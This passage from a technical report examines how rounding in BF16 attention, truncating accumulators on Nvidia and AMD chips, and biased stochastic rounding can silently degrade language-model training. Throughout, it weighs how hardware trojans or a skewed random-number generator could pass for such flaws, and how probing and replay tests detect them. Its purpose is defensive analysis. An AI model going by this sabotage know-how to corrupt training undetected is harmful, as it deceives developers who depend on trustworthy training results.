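The backward pass subtracts δ when it computes the gradient of each score, then multiplies by the attention weight and a fixed scale α. An excess of εₜ thus lowers every score gradient in the row by α times εₜ times the attention weight. The next step multiplies the score gradients by the keys and adds them up, so the query's gradient is off by αεₜ times the average key k̄ₜ, weighted by attention. To get the gradient of the parameters that produce the queries, the chip combines this with the layer's input xₜ and sums over all tokens:

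exact gradient − computed gradient = α Σₜ εₜ k̄ₜᵀxₜ.

Each k̄ₜᵀxₜ is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. If these matrices varied from token to token, their sum would stay small even with εₜ always positive. But Qiu and Yao found that they were very similar, both across tokens and across training steps. For instance, the matrices for tokens 50 and 718 at steps 6,610 and 6,619 had large entries in the same columns. One common matrix R can therefore stand in for all of them, and the error is approximately

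α(Σₜ εₜ)R.

Qiu and Yao added up the bracketed sum over steps 6,580 to 6,680, shortly before the failure, and found it consistently positive. This is the constant bias from the earlier derivation, and the network's own data determined its direction.

As the error built up along R, the spectral norm of the query parameters grew, and so did the network's activations. Larger scores tie more easily because BF16 numbers just above 128 are a whole unit apart. The number of rows with several scores tied for the largest began to rise before the loss exploded, at around step 7,000. Attention sinks, which are tokens that attract high scores from many others, also make these ties more likely.

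### The repair

Qiu and Yao's repair keeps the raw weights from being exactly 1. When two or more scores in the same row are within 0.001 of the row's largest score, m, the program subtracts between 2 and 8 times m instead of m if m is positive, and subtracts nothing if m is negative. In exact arithmetic, the attention output stays the same.

With this change and a multiple of 2, the 12-layer model trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion, using either AdamW or Muon. A larger GPT-2 was stable for 100,000 steps with AdamW. Since the repair targets only rows with near-ties, its success is good evidence that near-ties caused the failure.

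Simpler repairs would not have worked as well. Subtracting a small extra constant everywhere would make the largest raw weights round the same way each time, which would bring the bias back. Doubling m in every row could turn all the raw weights into zeros, causing a division by zero.

Su explains the repair's success differently. He says the extra subtraction shrinks the small terms to zero, so the tie rule works again. This requires large scores, because BF16 can represent numbers down to about 10⁻³⁸. Qiu and Yao's explanation, that the raw weights are no longer exactly 1, also covers rows with moderate scores.

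### The same failure on different chips

Qiu and Yao report consistent findings on Nvidia's A100 and RTX 4090 and on Huawei's Ascend 910B. Because these chips come from two manufacturers, a defect or trojan in one company's design is an unlikely explanation. The chips made the same error because they applied the same ordinary rounding rule to similar data.

Round-to-nearest is unbiased only when the digits it discards are evenly spread. When the data break that condition, correct hardware can produce a small error of constant sign that does not average out over many chips and moves the parameters in the same direction for thousands of steps. One would expect the same pattern from an arithmetic trojan, so a developer who finds it cannot conclude that someone tampered with the chip.

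The case also shows how an attack during training could overcome the two main obstacles: the attacker cannot predict the numbers in the circuit, and later steps repair earlier damage. The rounding rule was fixed and needed no information about the network. Training made the data regular enough for the errors to accumulate instead of cancelling, and later steps made the damage worse. However, nobody chose the error's effect, and the run failed visibly, which would not suit an attacker who wanted the developer to finish training a worse model.

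### Cause or symptom?

Qiu and Yao studied one failure in small GPT-2 models, and say that other architectures, larger models and formats such as FP8 need further study. They also found repeated largest scores and similar rank-one matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model from Meta, but do not claim that it would fail in BF16.

Su recognized the symptoms from Kimi K2, where scores also exploded in early attention layers, but he doubts that rounding is the whole explanation. The bias depends on values that mostly share a sign, which might explain why the first layer is unaffected, since its inputs have not yet passed through any attention. It does not explain why the explosion in K2 appeared only in layers 2 to 4, or why it was more likely with Muon than with Adam.

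He also asks whether the bias causes the collapse or results from it. The bias arises only when attention concentrates on a few tokens. But in a healthy small model he examined, the top token received less than 0.2 of the attention on average, and the top 400 together received 0.9. Concentrated attention might therefore mean that a model is already failing. If so, a repair that acts only on ties could prevent the explosion but leave a model that doesn't improve properly with scale.

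The GPT-2 experiments partly resolve this. When Qiu and Yao kept the data fixed and changed the precision of one product, training became stable. The rounding error was therefore necessary for the explosion in that run. This does not show that rounding made attention concentrate in the first place. A larger experiment from September 2026 provides better evidence on that point.

### A quieter failure in a larger model

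In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter language model on 50 billion tokens using FlashAttention-3, a newer version of the software. Training looked normal for the first 25 billion tokens. Then the size of the gradient grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 nats higher than with FP32 attention (a nat is the usual unit of a language model's loss). No calculation overflowed or returned an undefined value, so the software gave no warning.

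To find the source, they froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the attention part of the backward pass in FP32 in only two of the 24 layers. The typical gradient norm, which measures the gradient's overall size, fell from 5,354 to 18, so nearly all of the gradient had been numerical error.

Much of the error came through δ, as in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues derived the same formula for the effect of an error in δ, which is that error times the average key, and tested it on 127 documents. The formula typically left at most about 2% of the measured error unexplained. The trigger was almost the reverse of the one in GPT-2. To save an instruction, FlashAttention-3 scales the scores and subtracts the largest one in a single operation with a single rounding. As a result, the largest score does not always become exactly 0, and its raw weight, which should be exactly 1, can be slightly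 off.

Separating the two operations stopped the explosion, but on inputs saved from the failing run, the typical error in the query gradient was still 219% of the gradient's true size. The remaining error arises later, when the chip rounds the score gradients to BF16. In exact arithmetic, the score gradients in a row add up to zero, which cancels any component shared by all the keys. After rounding, they may not add up to zero, and the remainder multiplies the average key.

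Chen and colleagues give an example with four keys and the score gradients 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0, which sum to zero. BF16 cannot represent 1 + 3/1024 and rounds it to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024. If every key has 65,536 as its first entry and the scale α is 1/8, the first entry of the query's gradient should be 0, but the chip computes −24.

Their own repair, GProj, measures the leftover sum and subtracts its effect from the gradients. It reduced the typical query-gradient error to 0.34% and lengthened each training step by 4.7%, whereas an optimized version of FP32 attention lengthened it by 33%. The training runs in the table used the same data order and differed only in how they computed attention. Key smoothing, one of the alternatives, subtracts the average key before FlashAttention starts.

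| Attention method | Final loss | Tokens when the gradient norm first passed 10 | Typical score in layer 11 at 33.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 1.866 | 29.9 billion | 51,057 |
| With key smoothing | 1.903 | 33.2 billion | 17,272 |
| With the two operations separated | 1.679 | never | 49,158 |
| With GProj | 1.665 | never | 7 |
| FP32 attention | 1.665 | never | 7 |

The run with the two operations separated comes closest to what a patient saboteur might want. It finished without a spike, its gradients stayed small, and its loss was only 0.014 nats above the FP32 run's. Without the FP32 run for comparison, a developer would have had little reason to suspect the arithmetic.

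The last column bears on Su's question about cause and effect. Scores stayed small with accurate gradients and grew into the tens of thousands with inaccurate ones, so in this model the arithmetic error caused the extreme attention scores. Large scores then came with larger keys, which amplified the error. The comparison used one run per method, and the model lacked query-key normalization, a common safeguard against growing scores.

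BF16 training can also collapse for other reasons. Chen and colleagues also trained three smaller models, each with 102 million parameters and a more standard design. At the normal learning rate, the error from the attention backward pass never exceeded 1% of the gradient. At four times that rate, training became unstable, but the arithmetic was not responsible. At one peak, the gradient norm was 4,914 in the original calculation and 4,989 with an FP32 backward pass.

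### What happened to the repairs

Qiu and Yao's repair failed in the 450-million-parameter model. The loss stalled near 2.3, and Chen and colleagues stopped the run at 13.2 billion tokens. The scores had grown so large that near-ties were common, and subtracting twice the largest score then made the raw weights too small to be useful. With a largest score of 87, for example, no raw weight can be much larger than 10⁻³⁸, the bottom of FP32's normal range. By 12.6 billion tokens, this had wiped out the attention weights in about half the rows of the upper layers. The repair supports Qiu and Yao's diagnosis of GPT-2, but it does not work for every model.

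On the inputs saved from the failing run, FlashAttention-2 made the same errors as FlashAttention-3. Nvidia's cuDNN library and the fast attention routines in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, avoided the problem in the forward pass, but their query gradients still had errors typically more than twice the size of the true gradient.

Some developers now protect the saved output from rounding error. According to Chen and colleagues, Kimi K3 keeps it in FP32 during training. This removes the rounding error in the output but not the one in the score gradients. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi, so at least one team training a very large model considers the extra memory worthwhile. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) describes a version for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that adds corrections for tokens near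 the start of a text, where rounding the saved output needs particular care.

Formats with fewer bits can fail silently in other ways. *FLAMIA* (2026) describes 8-bit attention that multiplies the raw weights by a power of two before rounding, so that small ones do not vanish. To save work, the software also delays updating the largest score, which lets the raw weights exceed 1 for a while. The multiplier times the largest raw weight allowed must stay below 448, the largest value in the E4M3 format. If a programmer sets either too high, the chip reduces the largest weights to 448 without signaling an error, and the attention output is wrong.

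## Accumulators that lose low-order bits in commercial AI chips

The rounding errors in FlashAttention mostly arose when the chip stored a finished result in BF16. Commercial AI chips also lose digits earlier, while adding up the products. A circuit called a matrix unit performs most of these additions; Nvidia calls its version a tensor core and AMD a matrix core. Its accumulator departs from the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic to save time and circuitry, and the manufacturers publish only some details of how it works.

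### How a matrix unit adds

A circuit can add two floating-point numbers only after lining up their digits, much as people line up decimal points on paper. Doing this for one product at a time, and rounding after each, would be slow. A matrix unit therefore adds a whole block of products to the running sum at once. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, worked out the steps for Nvidia's tensor cores:

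1. The unit multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running sum, and shifts the digits of the other numbers to the right to match. It keeps a fixed number of fraction bits and drops everything beyond them.
3. It adds the shifted numbers, which causes no further error.
4. It converts the total to the output format. If that is FP32, it again drops any bits that don't fit.

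On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the FP8 circuits keep only 13 fraction bits in step 2. Suppose the running sum is 4,096 and the next 32 products are all 1.375. At that size the last bit kept is worth 0.5, so the circuits truncate each product to 1.0, and the sum grows by 32 instead of 44.

### Sums that stop growing

BF16 has eight significant bits, counting the leading 1. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones from there to 512. If a chip keeps a running sum in BF16 and adds 1 over and over, the sum reaches 256 and stays there. The exact next sum, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and ties round to the value whose last bit is 0, which is 256. In FP32 the same thing happens at 16,777,216. Hopper's FP8 accumulator stops at 16,384, even though it takes in 32 ones at a time, because it discards each 1 before the addition.

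Matrix units normally accumulate sums with more digits than BF16 has. But according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), some GPUs round a few partial sums to 16 bits for speed, and PyTorch allows this by default for BF16.

Now suppose the terms are spread evenly between 0 and 2, with an average of 1, and the BF16 sum has just reached 256. Round-to-nearest drops every term below 1 and turns every term above 1 into 2, so the sum still grows by 1 per term on average. Truncation drops every term, so the sum stops growing. The sum also stops growing under round-to-nearest once it reaches 512, where the gap between BF16 values widens to 4 and no term is more than half of it.

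Truncation makes sums too small in magnitude. In step 2 the unit truncates each product separately, so the errors partly cancel if the products have mixed signs, but in step 4 it truncates the total. Ootomo and Yokota (2022), in *Recovering single precision accuracy from Tensor Cores*, found that errors built up faster in tensor cores than in a GPU's ordinary FP32 circuits, which round to nearest. They matched the accuracy of ordinary FP32 by moving the running sum into those circuits and correcting for the rounding of the inputs.

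### What researchers found by probing chips

Researchers recovered most of these details by experiment. To find out how many bits a unit keeps, Xie and colleagues had it compute −1 + 1 + ε and halved ε until the answer was wrong. To identify the rounding rule, they used four sums, two positive and two negative, that lay a quarter or three quarters of the way between adjacent numbers the chip can represent. Only a chip that rounds down lowers all four. They then wrote software that followed the rules they had found, compared it with the chip on more than a million random inputs per instruction, and corrected it until every bit matched, except in the internal codes of some undefined results.

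Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, modeled eleven Nvidia GPUs in a similar way. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a separate reconstruction of two Nvidia generations, Ampere and Hopper, and reports the same bit counts for FP16. The table shows how many fraction bits each chip keeps when it aligns the products, and how many products it adds at once.

| Chip (design) | Bits kept, FP16 and BF16 | Products at once | Bits kept, FP8 | Products at once |
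|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (Volta) | 23 (FP16 only) | 4 | no FP8 | – |
| Nvidia A100 (Ampere) | 24 | 8 | no FP8 | – |
| Nvidia L40S (Ada Lovelace) | 24 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | 25 | 16 | 13 | 32 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 25 | 16 | 25 | 32 |
| AMD MI300X (CDNA3) | 24 | 8 | 24 | 16 |

Three generations of AMD chips each use a different method for 16-bit inputs. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) found in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that the MI100 adds each block exactly and then rounds once, to nearest. The MI200 series rounds to nearest after every addition. The MI300 series truncates the products and then rounds down at a later stage.

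None of the rounding modes in IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, fully describes what a tensor core does. Under any of those modes, the result depends only on the exact answer. But Khattak and Mikaitis got two different results from a V100 for the same exact sum, which was 2.25 plus two tiny products. The result was exact when the chip computed the 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, but both tiny products were lost when it computed the 2.25 as 1 × 2.25. The chip stores 1.5 × 1.5 with a smaller exponent than 1 × 2.25, which leaves room for the tiny products.

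*Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, an earlier study of the V100, T4 and A100, also found that raising an input can lower the sum. For example, suppose a unit with 23 fraction bits adds four products of 2⁻²⁴ to a running sum of 1. Each product is half the value of the last bit kept, so the unit drops all four and returns 1. If the running sum is slightly smaller, at 1 − 2⁻²⁴, its exponent is one lower, so the unit keeps the products and returns 1 + 2⁻²³.

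### DeepSeek-V3 and the 13-bit accumulator

The Chinese company DeepSeek encountered Hopper's short accumulator while developing DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model. It trained the model largely in FP8 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 modified to comply with export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the accumulator's precision at about 14 bits. In a preliminary test on two random matrices, with 4,096 products in each sum, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. The error gets worse with longer sums, which larger models and batches require. DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), gives 13 fraction bits, which agrees with the probing studies.

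DeepSeek kept the tensor cores from accumulating long sums. After every 128 products, its software moves the partial sum to the GPU's ordinary circuits and adds it to a running total in FP32. In the earlier example, 128 products of 1.375 add up to 176. At that size the last bit kept is worth 1/64, so the tensor core loses nothing. DeepSeek chose 128 as the shortest interval that made the sums much more precise without substantially slowing the computation. One group of threads can keep multiplying while another moves its sums.

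With this remedy and finer scaling of the inputs, FP8 training worked. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of BF16 training, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. It is less clear how much a model would lose without the remedy, because the 2% comes from a matrix test and the 0.25% from training with the remedy in place. DeepSeek writes that the short accumulator severely limits training accuracy in software that uses it by default, but neither figure measures that harm. Xie and colleagues write that the accumulator significantly degraded the training accuracy of DeepSeek's model, which goes further than DeepSeek's evidence.

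### Rounding down on AMD's MI300 series

Truncation on Nvidia chips treats positive and negative numbers alike. Xie and colleagues found that AMD's MI300X instead rounds down at one stage for 16-bit and TF32 inputs, so positive numbers shrink and negative ones grow in size. They had the chip compute

2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001,

where the last number is the running sum. The products are about 4.2 million each, and at that size the last bit the chip keeps is worth 0.25. It therefore rounds −0.000001 down to −0.25, and because the products cancel, −0.25 is also the final answer. Truncation would have given 0, which is much closer. In a simulation with random inputs, the errors leaned toward the negative side under rounding down and were symmetric under truncation.

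The rounding down has an innocent explanation. In two's complement, the usual way to store negative whole numbers in a computer, clearing the low bits of a number rounds it down. For example, −1 in eight bits is 11111111, and clearing the last four bits gives 11110000, which is −16. A designer who uses this encoding therefore gets rounding down without extra circuitry. In FP8 mode, the MI300X also has a check that sets the running sum to zero when it is far smaller than the products, which suggests that AMD's engineers knew about the problem. For the other formats, Xie and colleagues recommend using the matrix unit only to multiply and doing the accumulation in the ordinary FP32 circuits, which is much the same as DeepSeek's remedy.

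Because this error keeps its sign, it could do lasting harm in training, but it is very small. In the example, 0.25 is about one 17-millionth of each product. Khattak and colleagues confirmed the rounding down and found that the chip keeps 32 fraction bits at this stage when the running sum is larger than the new products, as it is for most of a long sum of similar terms. The bias is then about 256 times smaller for numbers of the same size.

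PyTorch also warns of a small negative bias in TF32 multiplication on the MI300. The bias reaches a few thousandths for typical random inputs, and the corresponding error on Nvidia chips is a third to half as large. PyTorch attributes the difference to Nvidia rounding to nearest in TF32, but Xie et al. and Khattak and Mikaitis both found that Nvidia truncates. None of these sources reports a training run that AMD's rounding damaged.

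### Small numbers that vanish on AMD's MI200 series

The smallest positive normal number in FP16 is about 0.00006. Positive subnormal numbers are smaller, have fewer significant digits, and go down to about 0.00000006. The matrix instructions for FP16 and BF16 on AMD's MI200 series replace all subnormal inputs and outputs with zero. In FP16 this changes a number by at most about 0.00006, but the relative error is 100%.

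That matters most in the backward pass, where very small numbers are common. If the chip replaces a small gradient with zero, that gradient contributes nothing to the weight update. PyTorch warns that some models may fail to converge when trained in FP16 on these chips, but it gives no example or measurement.

By default, PyTorch avoids the problem by converting FP16 inputs to BF16 during the backward pass. BF16 can represent much smaller numbers, but the gaps between its numbers are eight times as wide, so the conversion introduces rounding error. PyTorch has no equivalent remedy for BF16 inputs, but one is rarely needed because BF16 numbers are subnormal only below about 10⁻³⁸.

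Khattak and colleagues found that the MI100, the generation before the MI250, handled subnormal numbers correctly, and so does the MI300 series. A developer who moved a working FP16 program from an MI100 to an MI250 could therefore have seen training fail because the chip's arithmetic had changed, without any tampering.

### What has changed in newer chips

Nvidia's Blackwell generation removed the weakness that DeepSeek had found. Its FP8 circuits keep 25 fraction bits, as many as its 16-bit circuits. For FP4, Xie and colleagues found 35 bits, so four-bit training on these chips loses most of the precision when software rounds the inputs to FP4, before the matrix unit adds anything.

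The documentation has not kept up. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) describes a way to build very precise multiplication out of low-precision circuits, which works only if the accumulator adds certain whole numbers exactly. The paper therefore compares Nvidia's documentation with measurements:

- For Hopper's FP8 instruction, Nvidia states that the precision lies between half (FP16) and single (FP32).
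- For the standard matrix instruction, Nvidia promises at least single precision. Ada chips break this promise in FP8, with only 13 fraction bits.
- For the newer instructions of the B200 and B300, Nvidia specifies no accumulation precision at all. The paper's own test on a B200 found exact sums up to 16,777,216, but did not cover the B300.

Software can also change the arithmetic when a developer switches chips, even if the developer selects the same method on both. Transformer Engine, Nvidia's library for low-precision training, has an FP8 method that gives each block of numbers an FP32 scale factor. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains that on Blackwell data center chips, the library emulates this method with another format and keeps only the exponent of each scale factor.

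It is unclear whether CDNA4, the AMD generation after the MI300 series, still rounds down. Khattak and colleagues did not have access to one.

### Could tampering pass for a design choice?

An attacker who cut an accumulator from 25 fraction bits to 13, or replaced truncation with rounding down, would produce a chip that behaves much like one already on the market. Even a mismatch with the documentation would not prove tampering, as the Ada chips show. An H100 can also produce two legitimate results for the same FP8 multiplication. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one instruction uses the 13-bit accumulator, while another converts the inputs to FP16 and uses the 25-bit one. A developer who noticed a small deviation would have several innocent explanations to consider first.

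However, outsiders recovered these rules down to single bits by running ordinary programs on chips that anyone can buy. They also corrected each other. *MMA-Sim* gives 31 fraction bits for one stage of the MI300X, but Khattak and colleagues showed that the number is 32, which the software published with *MMA-Sim* already used. A trojan that changed the rounding rule for all inputs would be hard to hide from this kind of testing. A developer might even defeat it by accident, because DeepSeek's remedy works equally well whether an accumulator is short to save circuitry or because of sabotage, provided that the ordinary FP32 circuits are sound.

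However, these tests show only what a chip does, not what its designers intended. If every chip of a design contains the same trojan, a model based on tests of those chips will include the trojan's effect as one more undocumented feature. The tests also cover a tiny share of the possible inputs. A block of 16 products in an 8-bit format has about 10⁷⁷ possible input combinations, and Khattak and Mikaitis tested around 10⁷. They first missed a peculiarity in how the A100 adds extremely small products, and discovered it only after a user reported that their model's results differed from a GPU's.

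A trojan triggered by one rare input would probably escape such tests, but it would also act too seldom to bias a whole training run. A trigger that is common in training but rare among random numbers is a greater risk. The ties in FlashAttention are an example, because random inputs would seldom produce them. Tests that use numbers recorded from real training runs would be more likely to find such an error.

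## Random rounding in four-bit training

A fixed rounding rule can produce errors that accumulate in one direction, especially in four-bit formats, which have the widest gaps between numbers. Most developers who train in four bits therefore use stochastic rounding, in which the chip rounds gradients up or down at random. This removes the bias as long as the random numbers are good, so an attacker could target the random-number generator.

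### How random rounding removes the bias

Suppose a format contains only whole numbers and the chip has to store 0.3. Round-to-nearest gives 0 every time, so a thousand such numbers add up to 0 instead of 300. Stochastic rounding gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. The average result is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3,

which is exact. In general, a number that lies a fraction f of the way from one neighbor to the next rounds up with probability f. The error is then 1 − f with probability f, and −f with probability 1 − f, so it averages zero.

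Random rounding adds noise. The typical error of a single result is √(f(1 − f)) of a step, or 0.46 for f = 0.3, whereas round-to-nearest is off by only 0.3. But the random errors partly cancel when the results are summed, so the thousand numbers now add up to 300, give or take about 14.

### Too few random bits

The odds are exact only if the random numbers have enough digits. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar and Fasi, 2026) uses π as an example. Rounding its first 20 digits to four with exactly the right odds requires a random number of 16 decimal digits. Generating random digits takes time and circuitry, so a chip designer has a reason to use fewer.

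A common circuit for random rounding adds a random fraction to the part of the number that the chip is about to drop, and rounds up if the sum reaches 1. With four random bits, the fraction is one of 0, 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 15/16. If the dropped part is 0.3, only the four largest fractions bring the sum to at least 1, so the chip rounds up with probability 4/16 = 0.25 instead of 0.3. The average result is 0.05 of a step too low, as if the circuit had truncated 0.3 to four binary digits before rounding it at random.

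Fitzgibbon and Felix (2025), in *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits*, calculated the average bias over all fractions. With r random bits it is −1/2^(r+1) of a step, which is −1/32 for four bits. With no random bits it is −1/2, the bias of plain truncation. They describe two inexpensive repairs:

- The circuit can add an extra half of the smallest random step, here 1/32.
- It can first round the fraction to the nearest sixteenth.

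With either repair, 0.3 rounds up with probability 5/16, which is slightly too often, but other fractions round up slightly too rarely, and the average bias is zero. The first repair still leaves a small bias if the incoming numbers themselves have few digits. Most current hardware avoids the problem by using one random bit for each digit it drops. According to *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024), the product of two numbers with p significant bits needs only p random bits, but a quotient can need infinitely many.

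Fitzgibbon and Felix measured the effect of the bias by training a GPT-2 model with 354 million parameters for 30,000 steps. They stored the weights in eight bits, with no master copy, and rounded them after every update using three random bits. The final loss was 4.06 with the biased circuit and 3.14 with either repair, compared with 2.74 in 16-bit training. A smaller model diverged when trained with the biased circuit.

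A weight that receives alternating updates of plus and minus 1/16 of a step shows why. With three random bits, the upward update never takes effect, because 1/16 plus the largest random offset, 7/8, is less than 1. The downward update moves the weight down a whole step with probability 1/8, twice as often as it should. A positive weight therefore loses an eighth of a step on average per pair of updates, when it should stay the same. This experiment used eight-bit weights, and the damage could be smaller or larger for four-bit gradients.

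### Why four-bit gradients need it

Before rounding to FP4, software scales each block of numbers so that the largest is close to 6, the format's maximum. Round-to-nearest then turns scaled values below 0.25 into zero, which erases any number smaller than about 1/24 of the largest in its block. Stochastic rounding turns a value of 0.1 into 0.5 a fifth of the time and into zero otherwise, so small gradients are preserved on average.

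Scaling can add its own bias. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scale factors. Tseng, Yu and Park (2025) point out in *Training LLMs with MXFP4* that the standard procedure leaves about 3% of entries between 6 and 8 after scaling, and the chip then cuts these to 6. They avoid this clipping by multiplying all inputs by 3/4 before rounding and the finished product by 16/9. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 and more precise scale factors.

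One very large number in a block also makes the steps coarse for all the others, which increases the noise. Many developers therefore apply a Hadamard transform before rounding. It replaces the numbers in a group with their sums and differences, which spreads a large value over the whole group. The transform cancels out in the matrix multiplication. A random Hadamard transform first flips the signs of some numbers according to a random list.

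### What happened without it, or with it in the wrong place

Tseng and colleagues trained GPT models with 345 million to 6.7 billion parameters, simulating MXFP4 in the backward pass and keeping the forward pass in BF16. The table shows the validation loss of their 1.3-billion-parameter model after a short run and a long one.

| Backward pass | 42 billion tokens | 210 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
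| BF16 | 2.32 | 2.29 |
| MXFP4, round-to-nearest | 2.40 | not run |
| MXFP4, random Hadamard transform only | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| MXFP4, stochastic rounding only | 2.32 | 2.29 |
| MXFP4, both | 2.32 | 2.29 |

Either technique nearly closed the gap in the short training run, but the version without stochastic rounding fell behind in the long one, as one would expect from a small bias that takes time to become detectable above the noise.

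Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a much longer run, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 1% of FP8 training for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. Nvidia used stochastic rounding only for gradients and kept 16% of the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications) in BF16. When it removed stochastic rounding after 3.43 trillion tokens, the loss got worse. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, stochastic rounding of the weights or activations made training diverge, probably because it adds more error than round-to-nearest. Extending stochastic rounding from the gradients to everything in the backward pass made little difference. Most of the gap with FP8 came from the forward pass, since switching only that pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training reduced the gap from 1.5% to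 0.5%.

Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, got the opposite result. They trained Llama 3.1-8B on AMD's MI355X chips and counted the tokens it needed to reach a fixed validation target. With MXFP4 in both the forward and backward passes and no stochastic rounding, the model needed 26–27% more tokens than with FP8. With stochastic rounding it never reached the target, and a random Hadamard transform failed too. A Hadamard transform without random signs cut the extra tokens to 8–9%. They attribute this to randomness adding to an error that is already too large, especially in the multiplication that computes the weights' gradients.

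The setups differ too much to settle the disagreement. Cim and colleagues tested stochastic rounding without a Hadamard transform, whereas Nvidia combined the two and also protected some layers. But Tseng and colleagues succeeded in MXFP4 with stochastic rounding alone, so the missing transform cannot be the whole explanation. Their 3/4 scaling may have helped, and they left the forward pass in BF16. Cim and colleagues warn that their recipe may not suit other models. *MixFP4* (2026) also reports that stochastic rounding of gradients is useful, in models of 114 and 476 million parameters.

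The newest recipes keep the average exact with less noise. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) applies a random Hadamard transform, rounds the numbers to nearest, and corrects each block's scale factor for the resulting bias. Only the eight-bit scale factors then need stochastic rounding. On normally distributed numbers, the mean squared error was 4% higher than with round-to-nearest, whereas with ordinary stochastic rounding it was 160% higher. For a model with 1.9 billion parameters trained on 38 billion tokens, the gap to BF16 was 1.44%, compared with 1.92% for Nvidia's recipe.

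In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested this method on larger models, each trained on a trillion tokens with the last 15% of layers in BF16. The final gap to BF16 was just under 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and just under 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than the gaps with Nvidia's recipe, while repeated runs differed by at most 0.06% in training loss. When they put all layers of the 8-billion-parameter model in four bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with the exact average.

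Agrusa and colleagues also tried a biased method, Four Over Six, on the gradients of the 30-billion-parameter model. It tests two scale factors for each block and keeps the one with the smaller error. With the last layers in BF16, it did about as well as the unbiased methods. A bias in the gradients therefore does not always cause measurable harm. However, the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a developer could easily miss a harmful bias in a short trial.

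### The random-number generator as a target

With stochastic rounding, either neighbor is a valid result. If a tampered generator made 0.3 round up with probability 0.31, every stored value would still be a valid 0 or 1, but the average would be 0.01 of a step too high. After about 2,100 such roundings, the accumulated bias would be as large as the typical accumulated noise. If every chip had the same generator, they would all share this bias. Chips usually round a number's magnitude and keep its sign, so to push values consistently in one direction, the skew would have to depend on the sign.

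A generator whose numbers are evenly spread can still bias the results if the chip reuses those numbers. Suppose a chip rounds two factors of 0.3 with the same random number. Both become 1 with probability 0.3 and both become 0 otherwise, so the average product is 0.3 instead of 0.09, although each factor is right on average. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues assume independent random numbers in their proof that their gradients are unbiased. Nvidia's recipe is less exposed to this problem because it rounds only one of the two factors at random.

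A repeating pattern of random numbers can bias rounding, though predictability alone does not. If the same position in a matrix always gets the random fraction 0.5, a value of 0.3 there always rounds down. Agrusa and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect without any attacker. They narrowed the gap to BF16 by another 0.028 percentage points by drawing a new rounding pattern each time and separate random signs for each copy of the model.

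Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, recall how the NSA promoted a backdoored random number generator that became the default in a widely used encryption library. They then used a similar attack on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times to certify how far the input can change before a classifier's answer does. They altered the generator in NumPy, a common numerical library, so that some negative noise values became positive, and the certified distance came out up to 81 times too large. A subtler version still inflated it by up to 18 times, and standard randomness tests caught that version reliably only with more than 100,000 bits, although the official minimum for those tests is 100.

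That attack falsified the evaluation of a finished model. Dahiya and colleagues also cite two earlier attacks that planted backdoors during training by manipulating the order of the training data or the random changes made to training examples. Four-bit training has since brought random numbers into the arithmetic itself. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have instructions for stochastic rounding to FP4, so a trojan in the chip could alter the rounding without changing the data or the software.

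### Replaying the rounding and testing the average

Most software uses a pseudorandom generator, which calculates its whole sequence from a starting number, the seed. If the developer records the seed, the generator's formula and the unrounded inputs, a trusted computer can repeat every rounding and compare the results bit by bit. A skewed result then shows up as a mismatch, even if the rounding rules allowed it. Publishing the seed after the run lets outsiders do the same check while keeping anyone from exploiting the seed in advance. The method fails if the chip draws its random numbers from physical noise, because nobody can replay those.

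A developer without a full record can test the average. Panferov and colleagues ran the four-bit backward pass many times on the same data, with new random numbers each time, and compared the average gradient with one computed without four-bit rounding. After K repeats, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance/K.

The error keeps falling as K grows if the bias is zero, and otherwise levels off at the square of the bias. In this test on Llama-3.2-1B, the error kept falling for *Quartet II* and for Nvidia's recipe. It leveled off for Four Over Six, whose published version combines the choice of scale with stochastic rounding. Stochastic rounding with either of the two scale factors alone is exact on average, but picking the better one after rounding introduces bias.

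Because the test compares finished gradients, it would also detect two factors that share a random number, which a test of single roundings would miss. But it needs a reference gradient from hardware the developer trusts, and the repeats have to use the same random number generator as the training run. If the developer tests with random numbers from a separate software library, the test will miss a skewed generator on the chip.

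## Training on chips that compute wrongly

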